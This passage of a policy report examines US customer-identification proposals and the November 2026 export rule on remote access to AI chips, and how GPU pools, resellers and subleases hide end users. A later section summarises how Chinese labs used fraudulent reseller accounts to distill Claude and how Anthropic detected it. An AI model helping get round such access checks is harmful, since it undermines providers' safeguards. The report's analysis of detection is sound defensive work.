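The department estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 companies. The higher figure assumes that every telecommunications reseller in the country also resells cloud services. i2Coalition's *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), a response to the proposal, describes the group's members as mostly small and medium-sized businesses. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) argued that identity checks are costly, especially for small businesses, and do little to reduce abuse on a large scale. It preferred incentives for good security practices. The proposal did offer some incentive, since providers with strong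 measures against abuse could have applied for an exemption.

The Department of Commerce does not appear to have adopted its proposed customer identification rule. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* as proposed but not enacted. The department's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* for fiscal year 2026 names three important planned rules from its export control bureau, none of them on customer identification. The omission suggests that the rule is a low priority but does not prove that the department has abandoned it.

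Part of the proposal has also lost its legal basis. The reports on AI training and the duties for foreign resellers came from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Heim and colleagues used that order as their case study, so their account of US requirements is out of date, but their technical argument does not depend on the order. The basic duty to identify foreign customers comes from an order that Trump signed in January 2021. Export law has created a narrower incentive to check customers. Under the November 2026 rule, chip exporters are expected to keep records of foreign data centers' customer checks, according to National Law Review.

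### Privacy, trade secrets and mistakes

Customer checks create collections of personal data that hackers could steal or governments could demand. Foreign customers have particular reason to worry about American suppliers. Heim and colleagues note that in 2022 the US government ordered Microsoft, under a surveillance law, to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts. But they say their proposals cover only a few large companies, and that privacy laws usually protect people more strictly than companies. Suppliers could also keep most records themselves, release them only when the law requires it, and report on customers in allied countries to those customers' own governments.

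This reply is fairly convincing for a scheme with a high threshold, but much less so for the 2024 proposal, which would have covered every foreign customer, including individuals who rent one GPU. Even Egan and Heim's scheme would collect the home addresses of company owners.

Developers also worry about trade secrets, because usage records can reveal an upcoming model and the hyperscalers develop competing models. Heim and colleagues answer that suppliers already have most of this information for billing and maintenance, and that verification would not require them to read code or data. That is true of each supplier separately, but sharing records between suppliers would spread the information further, so it would need strict limits on what each company learns and who can use it.

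Mistakes by suppliers are probably the most serious risk for a small developer. If a supplier wrongly suspended a team renting 120 H100s at $2.35 per GPU-hour, the team would pay about $47,000 a week for GPUs it could not use, unless its contract provided for a refund. A large laboratory could call its account manager or move the work to another cluster, but a startup might find no other GPUs available.

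Suppliers could prevent some of these mistakes by checking further before they report or suspend a customer. The 2024 proposal would also have required providers to have a process for legitimate customers who failed an identity check or had their details stolen and used. It set no deadline for resolving such cases, and a two-month training run could end before the supplier corrected its error. Heim and colleagues mention milder measures, such as limiting a suspicious job while the supplier investigates. These would let a customer continue some of its work, but a supplier that suspected serious harm would have good reason to stop the job.

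## What US export rules require of chip sellers and data centers

In November 2026 the United States extended its export controls on AI chips to rented computing power. A company that sells chips to a data center abroad now has to find out who will use them. Many small developers will have to answer questions about their owners and clients, though most are not the target of the rules.

### Sales needed a license, rentals did not

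The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, first restricted AI chips in October 2022. It widened the restrictions a year later, as Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) describes. From November 17, 2023, exporters needed a license to send advanced chips to several dozen countries. The bureau would normally approve applications for countries such as Saudi Arabia and Vietnam and deny them for Macau, China and the other countries under a US arms embargo.

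The license requirement also applied to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or an embargoed country, wherever the chips were going. A seller therefore needed a license to ship H100s to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Germany. The bureau confirmed on May 31, 2026 that this was still the law, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau* (2026).

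In January 2009 the bureau advised that export rules did not cover computing capacity provided over a network, and it repeated this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy 1,000 H100s could therefore rent them in another country. Mondaq reports that the bureau's May 2025 warning about training models for restricted companies was also meant for chip sellers, but the warning concerned only possible weapons and military-intelligence uses.

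Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips. The National Law Review attributes this to data centers built to serve Chinese customers, and probably also to chips later sent to China illegally.

The Biden administration had tried a much broader approach. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide, with easier terms for 18 countries and quantity limits for many others. It would also have controlled exports of some models' weights, but the government never enforced the rule.

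### The new license requirement

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) replaced the Diffusion Rule on November 19, 2026. An exporter now needs a license if it knows advanced chips are going to a data center that gives, or will give, restricted companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 embargoed countries, including China, Russia, Iran and Venezuela, and the rule adds Macau to them.

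The bureau will review these applications case by case. Katten notes that direct sales to restricted companies still face a presumption of denial, except sales of some less powerful chips to China and Macau. A restricted company may therefore have a better chance of renting a powerful chip than of buying one.

The rule does not cover data centers on US soil. It applies only to exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country, even though its text uses the phrase "wherever located". A server shipped from a factory in California to a data center in Texas has not left the United States, so there is no export to license. National Law Review reaches the same conclusion and points out that the rule also refers to the "foreign data center". Coverage depends on the data center's location rather than its owner's nationality, so an American cloud company gets no exemption for its data centers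 abroad, as WilmerHale notes.

In June 2026, members of Congress Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act to deal with US data centers separately. The bill would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026).

### How many GPUs make 12 million

A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a total counts as two operations. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP. So 757 H100s total 11,984,824 TPP, just under the limit, and one more brings the total to 12,000,656, which exceeds it.

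The table uses the TPP figures from National Law Review. The last column shows how many of each chip a customer could have received in a year under the Diffusion Rule's exception for small orders, which allowed 26.9 million TPP without a license.

| GPU | TPP per GPU | GPUs needed to pass 12 million | Eight-GPU servers needed | GPUs allowed by the old exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 | 95 | 1,699 |
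| B200 | 36,000 | 334 | 42 | 747 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 223 | 28 | 498 |

At the March 2026 one-year price of $2.35 per GPU-hour, 758 H100s would cost about $15.6 million a year, so a well-funded Chinese startup could reach the limit. The 120-H100 job described earlier would use only 1.9 million TPP. If a restricted company rented Arcee's 2,048 B300s abroad, their total of about 111 million TPP would be about nine times the limit.

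The B300's figure is somewhat misleading for training. The export rules use the precision that gives a chip its highest TPP, which for the B300 is 4-bit arithmetic. A data center would therefore reach the limit with a third fewer B300s than B200s, even though the two chips are about equally fast at 16 bits, which is common in training.

The new limit is less than half the size of the old exception, but it counts only computing power that restricted companies can use. The exception counted every chip shipped to a customer, regardless of who would use it. An Indian startup that bought 2,000 H100s for its own work would have exceeded the exception under the Diffusion Rule, but it needs no license under the new rule because its own use does not count toward the 12 million.

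### Whose use counts

A data center operator must apply the limit to the total across linked data centers, which are sites connected by physical or digital networks so that they can share resources, balance workloads and copy data. If a restricted company rents 400 H100s at each of two linked sites, its 800 GPUs add up to about 12.7 million TPP, which exceeds the limit.

If two unrelated restricted companies each rent 400 H100s, they exceed the limit together but not individually. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) finds that the rule does not clearly resolve whether to combine their totals. The bureau's introduction refers to "an entity" in one place and to "companies" in another. A cautious operator would presumably add up the chips rented by all its restricted customers.

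The rule also covers some customers that are not restricted companies themselves. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), it applies if a data center's customer trains models for a restricted company, takes part in training them, or provides models to such a company. Suppose a French startup with a French parent rents 300 B300s in Norway to build a model for a Chinese carmaker. The chips' combined 16.2 million TPP could still count as computing power provided "for" the carmaker.

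The part about providing models could be very broad. Many small developers publish their weights, which restricted companies can then download, and it is unclear whether this counts as providing a model to them. The rule also abolished the Diffusion Rule's control on exporting model weights. Sending a Chinese company a finished model may therefore not require a license under that control, even though supplying chips to the data center that trained it might require one.

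### What a seller has to find out

Chip sellers cannot avoid the rule by not asking questions, because "knowledge" under US export law includes awareness that something is highly probable (Jones Day, *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power*, 2026). Under the new rule, sellers are also expected to get information about the data center's checks on its customers and to be able to show it to the bureau.

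These checks must cover whether people or companies in the restricted countries directly or indirectly own or control any customer. The bureau wants to prevent companies from escaping the rule by restructuring or spinning off a subsidiary. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says the required information is mainly about how the data center screens customers, which would be less intrusive than a complete customer list.

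If the data center will not or cannot provide enough information, the rule presumes that the seller knows about a prohibited use. Suppose a neocloud in the Netherlands orders 50 eight-GPU B300 servers but refuses to describe its checks, citing confidentiality. The server maker must then resolve the problem some other way, apply for a license or turn down the order. It cannot simply record that it found no evidence of Chinese customers.

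A seller that ships without a license must tell the recipient that a later change of use could require one. The bureau can notify individual companies in writing that they need a license for particular customers or transactions. US export law often exempts foreign products with only a small share of American content, but a seller that knows of a prohibited use cannot use that exemption for a foreign-made server containing the chips.

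### Later changes and the 50% test

A data center may acquire its chips legally and take on restricted customers a year later. If those customers' access exceeds 12 million TPP, the rule treats the change of use as a new transfer, even though the servers have not moved. Whoever makes the transfer, such as the owner or operator, needs a license, even if they bought the servers secondhand and had no part in the original export. Operators therefore have to keep checking their customers after delivery, for example when a foreign company buys one of them.

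The bureau also announced a new reading of its 2023 rule, which required a license for chips exported "for" a restricted company. In the bureau's view, the rule had always covered chips for a data center where a restricted company remotely used more than 50% of the total compute. It asked companies that had violated the requirement to report themselves.

Unlike the new limit, the 50% test as the bureau describes it has no minimum size. A small neocloud with 64 H100s that rents 40 of them to a Chinese startup provides only about 630,000 TPP, around 5% of the new limit. But the startup uses 62.5% of the compute, so exporting the chips could have required a license. A data center with 10,000 H100s would exceed the new limit by renting 758 of them to a similar customer, which is less than 8% of its capacity and far below the 50% threshold. Small providers may therefore need to worry more about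 the older 50% test.

### Licenses for five countries

The rule also requires a license for shipments of advanced chips to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who will use them. The bureau considers chips sent to these countries unusually likely to end up with prohibited users, and the Commerce Department can add other countries. It will weigh US national security, a country's own export controls and its cooperation on enforcement, according to National Law Review.

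Buyers with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter includes each transaction in a monthly report to the bureau. The reports list the companies involved and their parents, the destination, and the chips' model, TPP and quantity, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

The controls came as Southeast Asian data centers were drawing close attention. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that on November 23 the Commerce Department added seven companies from the region to its Entity List. One was Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company and major Nvidia customer accused of helping provide restricted chips to China.

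### Ninety days to get a license

Data centers that already provided a "significant" volume of computing power to restricted companies must get a license by February 17, 2027 to continue. Applying by then is not enough, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Data centers that miss the deadline may lose access to future chips. For shipments already on their way on November 19, companies had 30 days to complete delivery under the old rules.

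The bureau did not define "significant" for this purpose, although WilmerHale thinks it probably means the 12 million limit. The rule is also unclear about recommender systems, such as software that suggests products in online stores. It exempts computing power used only for these systems if the supplier reports it, but Katten found another passage in which the bureau requires operators to have a license after serving such systems for 90 days. Systems that generate text, images or software do not qualify in any case, so the exemption is of little use to most model developers.

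### What changes for a small developer

The rule does not cover an American startup that rents GPUs in the United States. If the startup rents abroad, the provider may ask who owns it and whether it trains models for anyone else. An American startup that ships its own servers to Singapore needs no license under the five-country requirement, but as the exporter it has to report the shipment to the bureau.

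According to Katten, data centers in Europe can continue to buy American chips and serve ordinary customers. A startup in Berlin that trains models for European clients needs no license, no matter how many GPUs it rents. The rule depends on where companies and their parent companies are based, so a Chinese founder living in Berlin does not make the startup a restricted company.

A Chinese investor with a 10% stake would not normally count as the startup's parent, but the provider's checks have to cover indirect ownership and control. Holland & Knight reads the rule as going beyond formal ownership, so rights such as a veto over major decisions could matter. A startup that can quickly show who owns its shares and who appoints its board will probably have less trouble with these checks.

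The change most affects developers in the five countries. Under the Diffusion Rule's exception, a startup in Brazil could have bought up to 1,699 H100s in a year without a license. The new rule abolished that exception, so the startup's supplier generally needs a license even for one eight-GPU server, although a few special exceptions remain. Licensing adds paperwork and delay, on top of the months that buyers elsewhere already wait for GPUs.

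The requirement also covers transfers within a country, so a Brazilian startup would apparently need a license to sell its used server to another Brazilian company. That could lower the resale price, which can determine whether buying is cheaper than renting. A lender that wanted to seize and sell the server would face the same problem.

Renting is easier because a Brazilian startup can use GPUs already installed in Brazil, or rent in the United States or Europe, without becoming a restricted company. But local neoclouds need licenses to expand, while American cloud companies can bring in chips after meeting the reporting requirement. Developers in these countries may therefore come to depend more on the hyperscalers, whose posted prices are usually higher than the neoclouds'.

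### Does the bureau have the authority?

The bureau calls the rule "a logical extension of existing controls". On this view, the bureau is still regulating chips, not cloud services, because the license is for exporting or transferring the hardware. US export regulations define an in-country transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user within the same foreign country. A data center that starts renting its GPUs to a restricted company could fit this definition even if the GPUs stay where they are.

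WilmerHale questions whether the bureau has the legal authority for all of this. The rule appears to require a license for a service that the bureau had long left unregulated. The bureau had also supported a bill to give it this power, apparently because it believed it needed the legislation.

That bill, the Remote Access Security Act, passed the House of Representatives by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026 (Wise, 2026, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access*). It would amend the main export control law, passed in 2018, to let the bureau regulate remote access directly, license it and penalize violations. Senators from both parties sponsored a Senate version, but the bill had not become law when the bureau issued its rule.

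The license requirement at the time of sale seems easiest to defend, since export law has long restricted goods based on their intended use. The duties on data centers that already have their chips are more open to challenge. WilmerHale points out that the bureau did not identify which prohibition the 90-day licenses are supposed to lift. The new reading of the 2023 rule is also awkward, because a company that followed the bureau's earlier advice may now have to report itself for doing so.

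Congress could settle much of the dispute. Lau and colleagues report that lawmakers were trying to attach chip restrictions to the annual defense bill. One proposal, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them.

### The case for and against the rule

The main argument for the rule is that controls on sales achieve little if the same company can rent the same chips in another country, since a model trained on rented H100s is just as capable as one trained on purchased H100s. The bureau is worried about uses such as developing weapons and attacking computer networks, and the theft of algorithms. The rule is also better targeted than the Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses for many buyers with no connection to China. Enforcing it through sellers is practical because data centers need them for their next order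 of chips.

But the limit applies to computing speed, not total computation. 757 H100s running for a year at 40% of their maximum speed would perform about 9.4 × 10^24 operations, roughly seven times as many as Arcee needed for Trinity Large. The rule therefore slows a restricted company's training more than it prevents it. A lower limit would prevent more training, but it would also require data centers to investigate many smaller customers.

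The rule also does little to stop criminals or terrorists from making dangerous models, for the reasons given earlier, but it mainly targets companies in China.

The US has been less strict about selling chips to China than the rule might suggest. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security began reviewing applications case by case to sell H200-class chips to China and Macau, if the chips were below 21,000 TPP and met a limit on memory speed. According to Lau and colleagues, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 11, more than 1,000 times the 758 H200s that would pass the new rental limit. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later halted H200 shipments to China. Licenses let the government choose the buyers, but a New York Times investigation found that some approved companies had ties to blacklisted firms or to suppliers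 of China's military.

How much the rule affects small developers will depend largely on how cautious suppliers are. A data center may refuse a startup with a minority Chinese investor or one Chinese client, even though the rule does not require it to. Checking such a startup takes time, and a mistake could cut off the data center's supply of chips, so refusing an order of eight GPUs may be cheaper than checking the customer.

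## How the purchasing arrangement changes a supplier's control

A supplier can only check or refuse customers it knows about. When a small developer rents through a reseller or joins a pool, the company that runs the GPUs may never learn the developer's name, let alone who owns it.

### Seven arrangements compared

Small developers buy GPUs, rent them directly, or get them through a reseller, a sublease, a marketplace, or a private or public pool. In a sublease, a company that rented a cluster for its own work rents out part of it, usually because it has GPUs to spare.

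In the table, the supplier is the company that runs the GPUs or, for an outright purchase, sells them. The private pool has one account with its supplier. The last column covers only the US export rule of November 2026, and only for chips outside the United States. The company that sold the chips to the data center may also be liable if it knew about a prohibited use.

| Arrangement | Does the supplier know the end user? | Can it measure that user's consumption? | Can it stop one user alone? | Who checks new users? | Who could be liable? |
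|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct rental | Usually | Yes | Yes | Supplier | Supplier |
| Outright purchase | Only at the time of sale | No | No | Seller, then the owner | Seller for the sale, owner for later changes of use |
| Reseller | Only if the reseller shares its records | Usually only the reseller's total | Only if the user has its own servers | Reseller | Supplier, possibly the reseller |
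| Sublease | Often not | Usually only the tenant's total | Rarely | Tenant, if anyone | Supplier, possibly the tenant |
| Marketplace | The marketplace does, but the machine's owner often does not | Yes | Yes | Marketplace | Machine's owner, possibly the marketplace |
| Private pool | Only if the pool operator shares its records | Only the pool's total | Only through the pool operator | Pool operator | Supplier, possibly the pool operator |
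| Public pool | Usually | Yes | Yes | Public body | Whoever owns or runs the GPUs |

Whether a supplier can stop just one user depends mostly on how the intermediary divides up the machines. If a reseller gives each client whole servers, the supplier can meter those servers and switch them off without knowing the client's name. In a pool, the scheduler may run three members' jobs on the same server in one day, so the supplier needs help from the pool's operator to stop one of them.

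Without that help, the supplier would have to suspend the whole pool. Suppose a member with 256 of a pool's 2,048 H100s breaks the rules and the supplier shuts down the cluster for a week. The other members would lose about 301,000 GPU-hours, worth about $707,000 at the March 2026 one-year price of $2.35 per GPU-hour. A supplier would probably hesitate to shut down a cluster on suspicion alone. The other members could also lose a training run because of another company's conduct.

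A marketplace splits the supplier's role between the machine's owner and the marketplace operator. The owner can end a rental, but the user can then rent a similar machine from someone else. The operator can close the user's account, which ends their access to every machine listed there. As with any direct rental, how well the operator knows the user depends on what it asks for at registration.

Subleases probably get the weakest checks. A startup with spare GPUs wants to recover some of its costs and is unlikely to have anyone whose job is to screen users. San Francisco Compute lets buyers sublease unused time through its marketplace, so it can at least see both parties to the deal. With a private sublease, the supplier may not know there is a second user.

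Public pools give suppliers more control than private ones because they usually don't put an intermediary between the user and the supplier. In India, an approved startup pays the cloud company directly for its share of the bill, so the cloud company knows who the startup is. In the EU, public bodies both approve the users and run the supercomputers.

An outright purchase ends the seller's control over the server, and the new owner can see and stop every job on it. If the owner rents out the server at night, it becomes a supplier and has the same five questions to answer about its tenant.

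### Who is liable

An intermediary does not protect the supplier from the export rule, which also covers access through other companies. WilmerHale says liability extends to anyone who possesses or is responsible for the hardware. A neocloud possesses the servers in its data center, and a pool operator that assigns GPUs to members might count as responsible for the hardware.

The duty also depends on what each company knows. A neocloud that has no reason to suspect a sublease may not have violated the rule. But if it cannot describe its customer checks, it may have trouble buying more servers.

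Katten lists an "opaque reseller or broker arrangement" among the things that can trigger the license requirement, even in an allied country. It also advises lenders to look at export controls before financing a data center and to consider treating violations as a loan default. A neocloud could therefore have trouble with its lender because of a tenant it has never dealt with directly. This gives it a financial reason to avoid pools and resellers that don't disclose their users' names.

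### A pool of 2,048 GPUs

A pool might rent 2,048 H100s, or about 32.4 million TPP, from a neocloud outside the United States and admit a startup whose parent company is in China. The startup's share would be 256 GPUs, or 4.1 million TPP, but the pool would let it use up to 1,024 GPUs for a week at a time. Those 1,024 GPUs provide 16.2 million TPP, well above the export rule's limit of 12 million. A startup would exceed that limit with 758 H100s.

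Such peaks are one of the main reasons to join a pool. Using 1,024 GPUs for one week takes as many GPU-hours as using 256 for four weeks. The table compares the records of a four-week period in both cases, assuming that the startup uses no GPUs outside its peak week and that other members use every GPU it leaves free.

| Record for four weeks | Startup uses 256 GPUs throughout | Startup uses 1,024 GPUs for one week |
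|---|---|---|
| Pool's total | 1,376,256 GPU-hours | 1,376,256 GPU-hours |
| Startup's total | 172,032 GPU-hours | 172,032 GPU-hours |
| Startup's average | 256 GPUs (4.1 million TPP) | 256 GPUs (4.1 million TPP) |
| Startup's peak | 256 GPUs (4.1 million TPP) | 1,024 GPUs (16.2 million TPP) |

The two cases differ only in the startup's peak GPU count. A neocloud that meters the pool as a whole sees 2,048 busy GPUs in both cases, and a monthly statement for each member would show the same total for the startup. To tell the cases apart, the neocloud would need to know how many GPUs the startup had at each point during the month. The pool's scheduler records this, but the neocloud normally has no access to that record.

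National Law Review quotes the rule as applying to a data center that "is providing or will provide" access above the limit, so a company selling the neocloud more servers has to ask about future use as well as past use. Because the pool's membership agreement already entitles the startup to 1,024 GPUs, the neocloud needs to know what the agreement allows, not just what the startup has used.

The startup could also exceed the limit without any peak. Suppose another subsidiary of its parent rents 512 H100s directly from the same neocloud. With the startup's 256, the total is 768 GPUs, or about 12.2 million TPP. Katten advises data centers to add up the compute they allocate to each customer group across linked sites. The neocloud can do this only if it knows the parent company of every member of the pool.

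### What the rule leaves unclear

The passage that sets the limit mentions access to more than 12 million TPP but no time period. The figure could mean the startup's average use, its peak use, or the amount it is entitled to use.

TPP measures how fast chips can work, regardless of how long anyone uses them, which is a good reason to apply the limit to peak use. If the limit applied to average use over a year, a Chinese company could use all 2,048 H100s for 19 weeks and stay below it. Allowing that would be hard to reconcile with the rule's purpose. BIS (2026), the bureau that issued the rule, said it is meant to stop companies from getting around chip restrictions by renting abroad.

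If every peak counts, the scheduler could put the startup over the limit by giving it 758 idle GPUs for ten minutes, which is about $300 worth of compute. Counting entitlements would be even stricter, because in a pool where any member can use whatever is idle, the startup arguably has access to all 2,048 GPUs from the day it joins, even if it never uses more than 256. A neocloud that wants to be safe would have to plan for the strictest reading.

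The rule also leaves unclear whether the neocloud has to add up the use of unrelated restricted companies. If it does, three startups with Chinese parent companies, each with a share of 256 GPUs, would together exceed the limit on an ordinary day.

The older 50% test raises a similar difficulty. Holland & Knight quote the bureau as applying it to a restricted company that uses "greater than 50 percent of total compute". As quoted, "total compute" could mean what the data center has or what its customers use. If the pool is the data center's only customer, the startup uses exactly half of the compute during its peak week and one-eighth over the four weeks. If 100 of the other GPUs are broken or idle during the peak week, the startup uses 53% of the compute in operation.

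In the bureau's view, the 2023 rule also covers chips that a restricted company purchases "directly or indirectly", which may create another problem for a pool that buys its cluster instead of renting it. A startup that owns one-eighth of the cluster might count as an indirect purchaser, however little it uses the GPUs.

If the peak does count, someone needs a license before the scheduler gives the startup its 758th GPU, which could happen overnight. The neocloud would not know when this happened. The pool operator would know, but it might not realize that it needs a license.

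Pools that already had such a member face the same uncertainty about the February 2027 deadline, because the rule does not define the "significant" volume of compute that requires a license. A startup that averages 4.1 million TPP and occasionally reaches 16.2 million might or might not meet that threshold.

The bureau may still clarify some of this. It is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) names the threshold and how it combines compute as key issues for companies to raise.

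### Evidence on sublets and resold access

In early 2026 SemiAnalysis, which talks to many buyers, heard of companies subletting parts of the clusters they had rented. It gave no figures, but the anecdote is plausible because on-demand GPUs were sold out and some of the largest neoclouds had stopped renting out single servers. A developer that needed eight GPUs might have had to get them from another customer.

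Nothing in SemiAnalysis' account suggests that these tenants did anything dangerous. But when a customer sublets its GPUs, the provider sees the same customer, bill and number of GPUs as before. If the provider monitors how busy the GPUs are, it may notice a change in the pattern of use, but it cannot tell from this whether the customer has started a new project or found a tenant.

The evidence about access to finished models is much better. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) reported that three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers for training their own models. The accounts produced more than 16 million exchanges, over 13 million of them for MiniMax. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so the companies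 went through resellers. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

Anthropic did not know who was behind the accounts when they were opened. Each account probably looked unremarkable, since 16 million exchanges across 24,000 accounts is an average of fewer than 700 each. Many of the requests would have seemed harmless on their own, and the reseller's network also carried requests from unrelated customers. Some of the traffic came through other companies' cloud platforms, where Anthropic presumably had less information about the customer.

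Anthropic was able to detect these campaigns because it could see what people asked its models. When it compared accounts, it found large numbers of similar requests aimed at the same few abilities. It also had network addresses, payment details and request timing, and other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. It traced accounts in DeepSeek's campaign to individual researchers, and it detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved to it within 24 hours.

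This information comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in the matter as both the seller and a supporter of export controls. Anthropic counted only the accounts it found and did not say how many resellers serve legitimate customers. Its evidence therefore shows that resold access can hide a very large user, but not that most resellers hide one.

In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a different use of resold access. It found that AI-assisted cyberattacks had risen markedly since September, according to *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* (Folha de Pernambuco, 2026). The attackers combined automated tools with either cheap open models or illegally resold access to models. They exploited no new kinds of weakness, but they could attack faster, more persistently and at low cost.

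The newspaper gives no figures for either route and does not describe what the model companies noticed. In general, a company whose model is resold can read the requests but sees the reseller's account instead of the attacker's. If attackers run an open model themselves, its developer sees none of their activity. A cloud company that rents them the server sees a paying customer using a few GPUs.

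### From model access to compute

Anthropic's experience is relevant to compute because a supplier that checks accounts one at a time can miss a large user whose activity is spread over many of them. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) warns of the same problem with data centers, where several customers may share resources and intermediaries may obscure who ultimately gets the computing power.

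Anthropic recognized the campaigns largely by what the requests contained. A compute supplier would find the pattern harder to spot because it normally cannot read its customers' code or data. It would have to rely on payments, network addresses and, except on bare-metal servers, how busy the GPUs were.

A large training run, however, is harder to split across accounts than a series of questions to a model. Anyone can send each question from a different account, and each answer is useful by itself. Training on 758 H100s requires connecting them on one fast network, usually in one building. If a hundred unrelated accounts rented servers there and constantly exchanged data, the provider would have a good chance of noticing.

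Opening thousands of accounts with a model company may cost little, but prepayments, sales calls and low quotas for new accounts make it hard to assemble a cluster under many false names.

The evidence therefore applies best to small jobs. Fine-tuning an open model, or running one for a cyberattack, can take a single server, which a user could rent under a false name or from a careless reseller. For large jobs, the greater risk is an intermediary that already has a cluster under its own name. It needs only one real account, and it can pass a know-your-customer check honestly because the supplier checks only the intermediary.

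Model companies and compute suppliers also see different parts of the same activity. Anthropic could see the answers its models gave, but not the GPUs on which the Chinese companies trained their models. Whoever supplied those GPUs may have seen a large training run without knowing where the training data came from. Anthropic says it now shares technical indicators with cloud companies and other AI laboratories, which could help link those answers to the training runs.

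### Why a pool operator may be a better judge

Despite these drawbacks, suppliers have a reason to work with intermediaries, because the operator of a small pool can vet developers more closely than a large supplier can. Without a pool, many small developers would open an account online with a distant company. Together AI, for example, has more than 8,000 customers, and spending just one hour on each would take one employee about four years. The operator of a sixteen-member pool can spend several days on each applicant, visit its office and speak to people who have worked with its founders.

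An investor that runs a pool has even better information. Before investing, it normally finds out who owns a startup's shares and who controls the board, and it usually hears about changes at the next funding round. The export rule requires data centers to check these facts. A cloud company has to piece them together from forms and public registers, and may not hear that a foreign company has bought its customer.

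The operator is also better placed to judge what a job is for. Members describe their plans when they request time on the cluster, and the operator can see over the following months whether they build what they described. If AMP's image-generation company wanted to train on virus data, the operator would have good reason to ask why, whereas a cloud company would probably see only a change in GPU use.

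A pool's scheduler records which member used how many GPUs and when. In the example of 2,048 H100s, the operator has a record of the startup's peak usage, which the neocloud lacks. The operator of a well-run pool can therefore have more precise information than the supplier would get from its own meters.

Pools could also make membership conditional on safety terms, such as requiring members to protect their model weights, test models for dangerous abilities before releasing them, report large training runs and not sublet their compute. A single neocloud could impose the same conditions, but in normal times a customer that disliked the terms would go to a competitor. A pool has more leverage if it offers GPUs well below the market price or during a shortage. Public pools already approve individual projects and limit what users can do with the compute.

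If the supplier might suspend all members because of one, they have their own reason to support strict admission and will want to know whom the operator lets in. Customers of an ordinary cloud company, by contrast, rarely know or care who else rents from it.

This is a strong case, but it depends on the operator wanting to find problems. An operator that owes rent on a long contract loses money on every idle GPU, so it will be tempted to admit a doubtful applicant when demand is weak. An investor that reports one of its own startups may destroy its investment. Investors also mainly check whether a company is likely to succeed, so a large Chinese client may make a startup more attractive to them, even though serving that client could count toward the export rule's limit.

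Familiarity can also make an operator less careful. An operator that knows the founders well may not notice that someone has stolen an employee's password, or that a member is lending its GPUs to a friend's company. A supplier that relies only on usage data might notice a login from an unexpected country sooner.

There appear to be no published figures on how often pools refuse or expel members, or on how their mistakes compare with those of cloud companies. The argument that pools vet better rests on what their operators are in a position to know. That justifies using the operators' knowledge, but not leaving all the checking to them.

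### Separate accounts or one account

Y Combinator chooses which startups can use its cluster, but each startup rents directly from Together AI through its own account. Together AI therefore knows how many GPUs each startup is using and for how long. It can see a peak in usage as it happens and suspend one startup while the others keep working. If the pool of 2,048 H100s worked this way, the neocloud could see the startup's 1,024 GPUs in its own records, but it would still have to find out that the startup's parent company was Chinese.

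Y Combinator and Together AI have also both accepted each startup on the cluster, but this may be less protection than it seems. Y Combinator picks companies mainly for their prospects, and Together AI might rely on that choice instead of doing its own checks. Together AI's announcement says startups can have GPUs ready in minutes, and does not mention checks on users or safety conditions. Separate accounts also don't reveal whether a startup is sharing its GPUs or training a model for someone else.

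Pools have legitimate reasons to prefer a single account. The operator can use its own credit and move idle GPUs between members without asking the supplier. A single account also keeps members' plans private from a supplier that might compete with them or try to win them as direct customers.

Much of this is possible even if the supplier knows who the members are. One company can pay the bill while each member has its own login and a separate record of its use. Privacy is harder to preserve, because the record that shows a peak above the export limit may also reveal that a member is training a large new model.

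## Ways to keep checks working in shared purchases, and their cost

Banks have dealt with a similar problem for decades. A small bank often makes payments for its customers through an account at a large bank in another country, an arrangement called correspondent banking. The large bank knows the small bank but generally has no direct relationship with those customers. Large international banks provide this service to thousands of other banks.

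### How banks treat intermediaries

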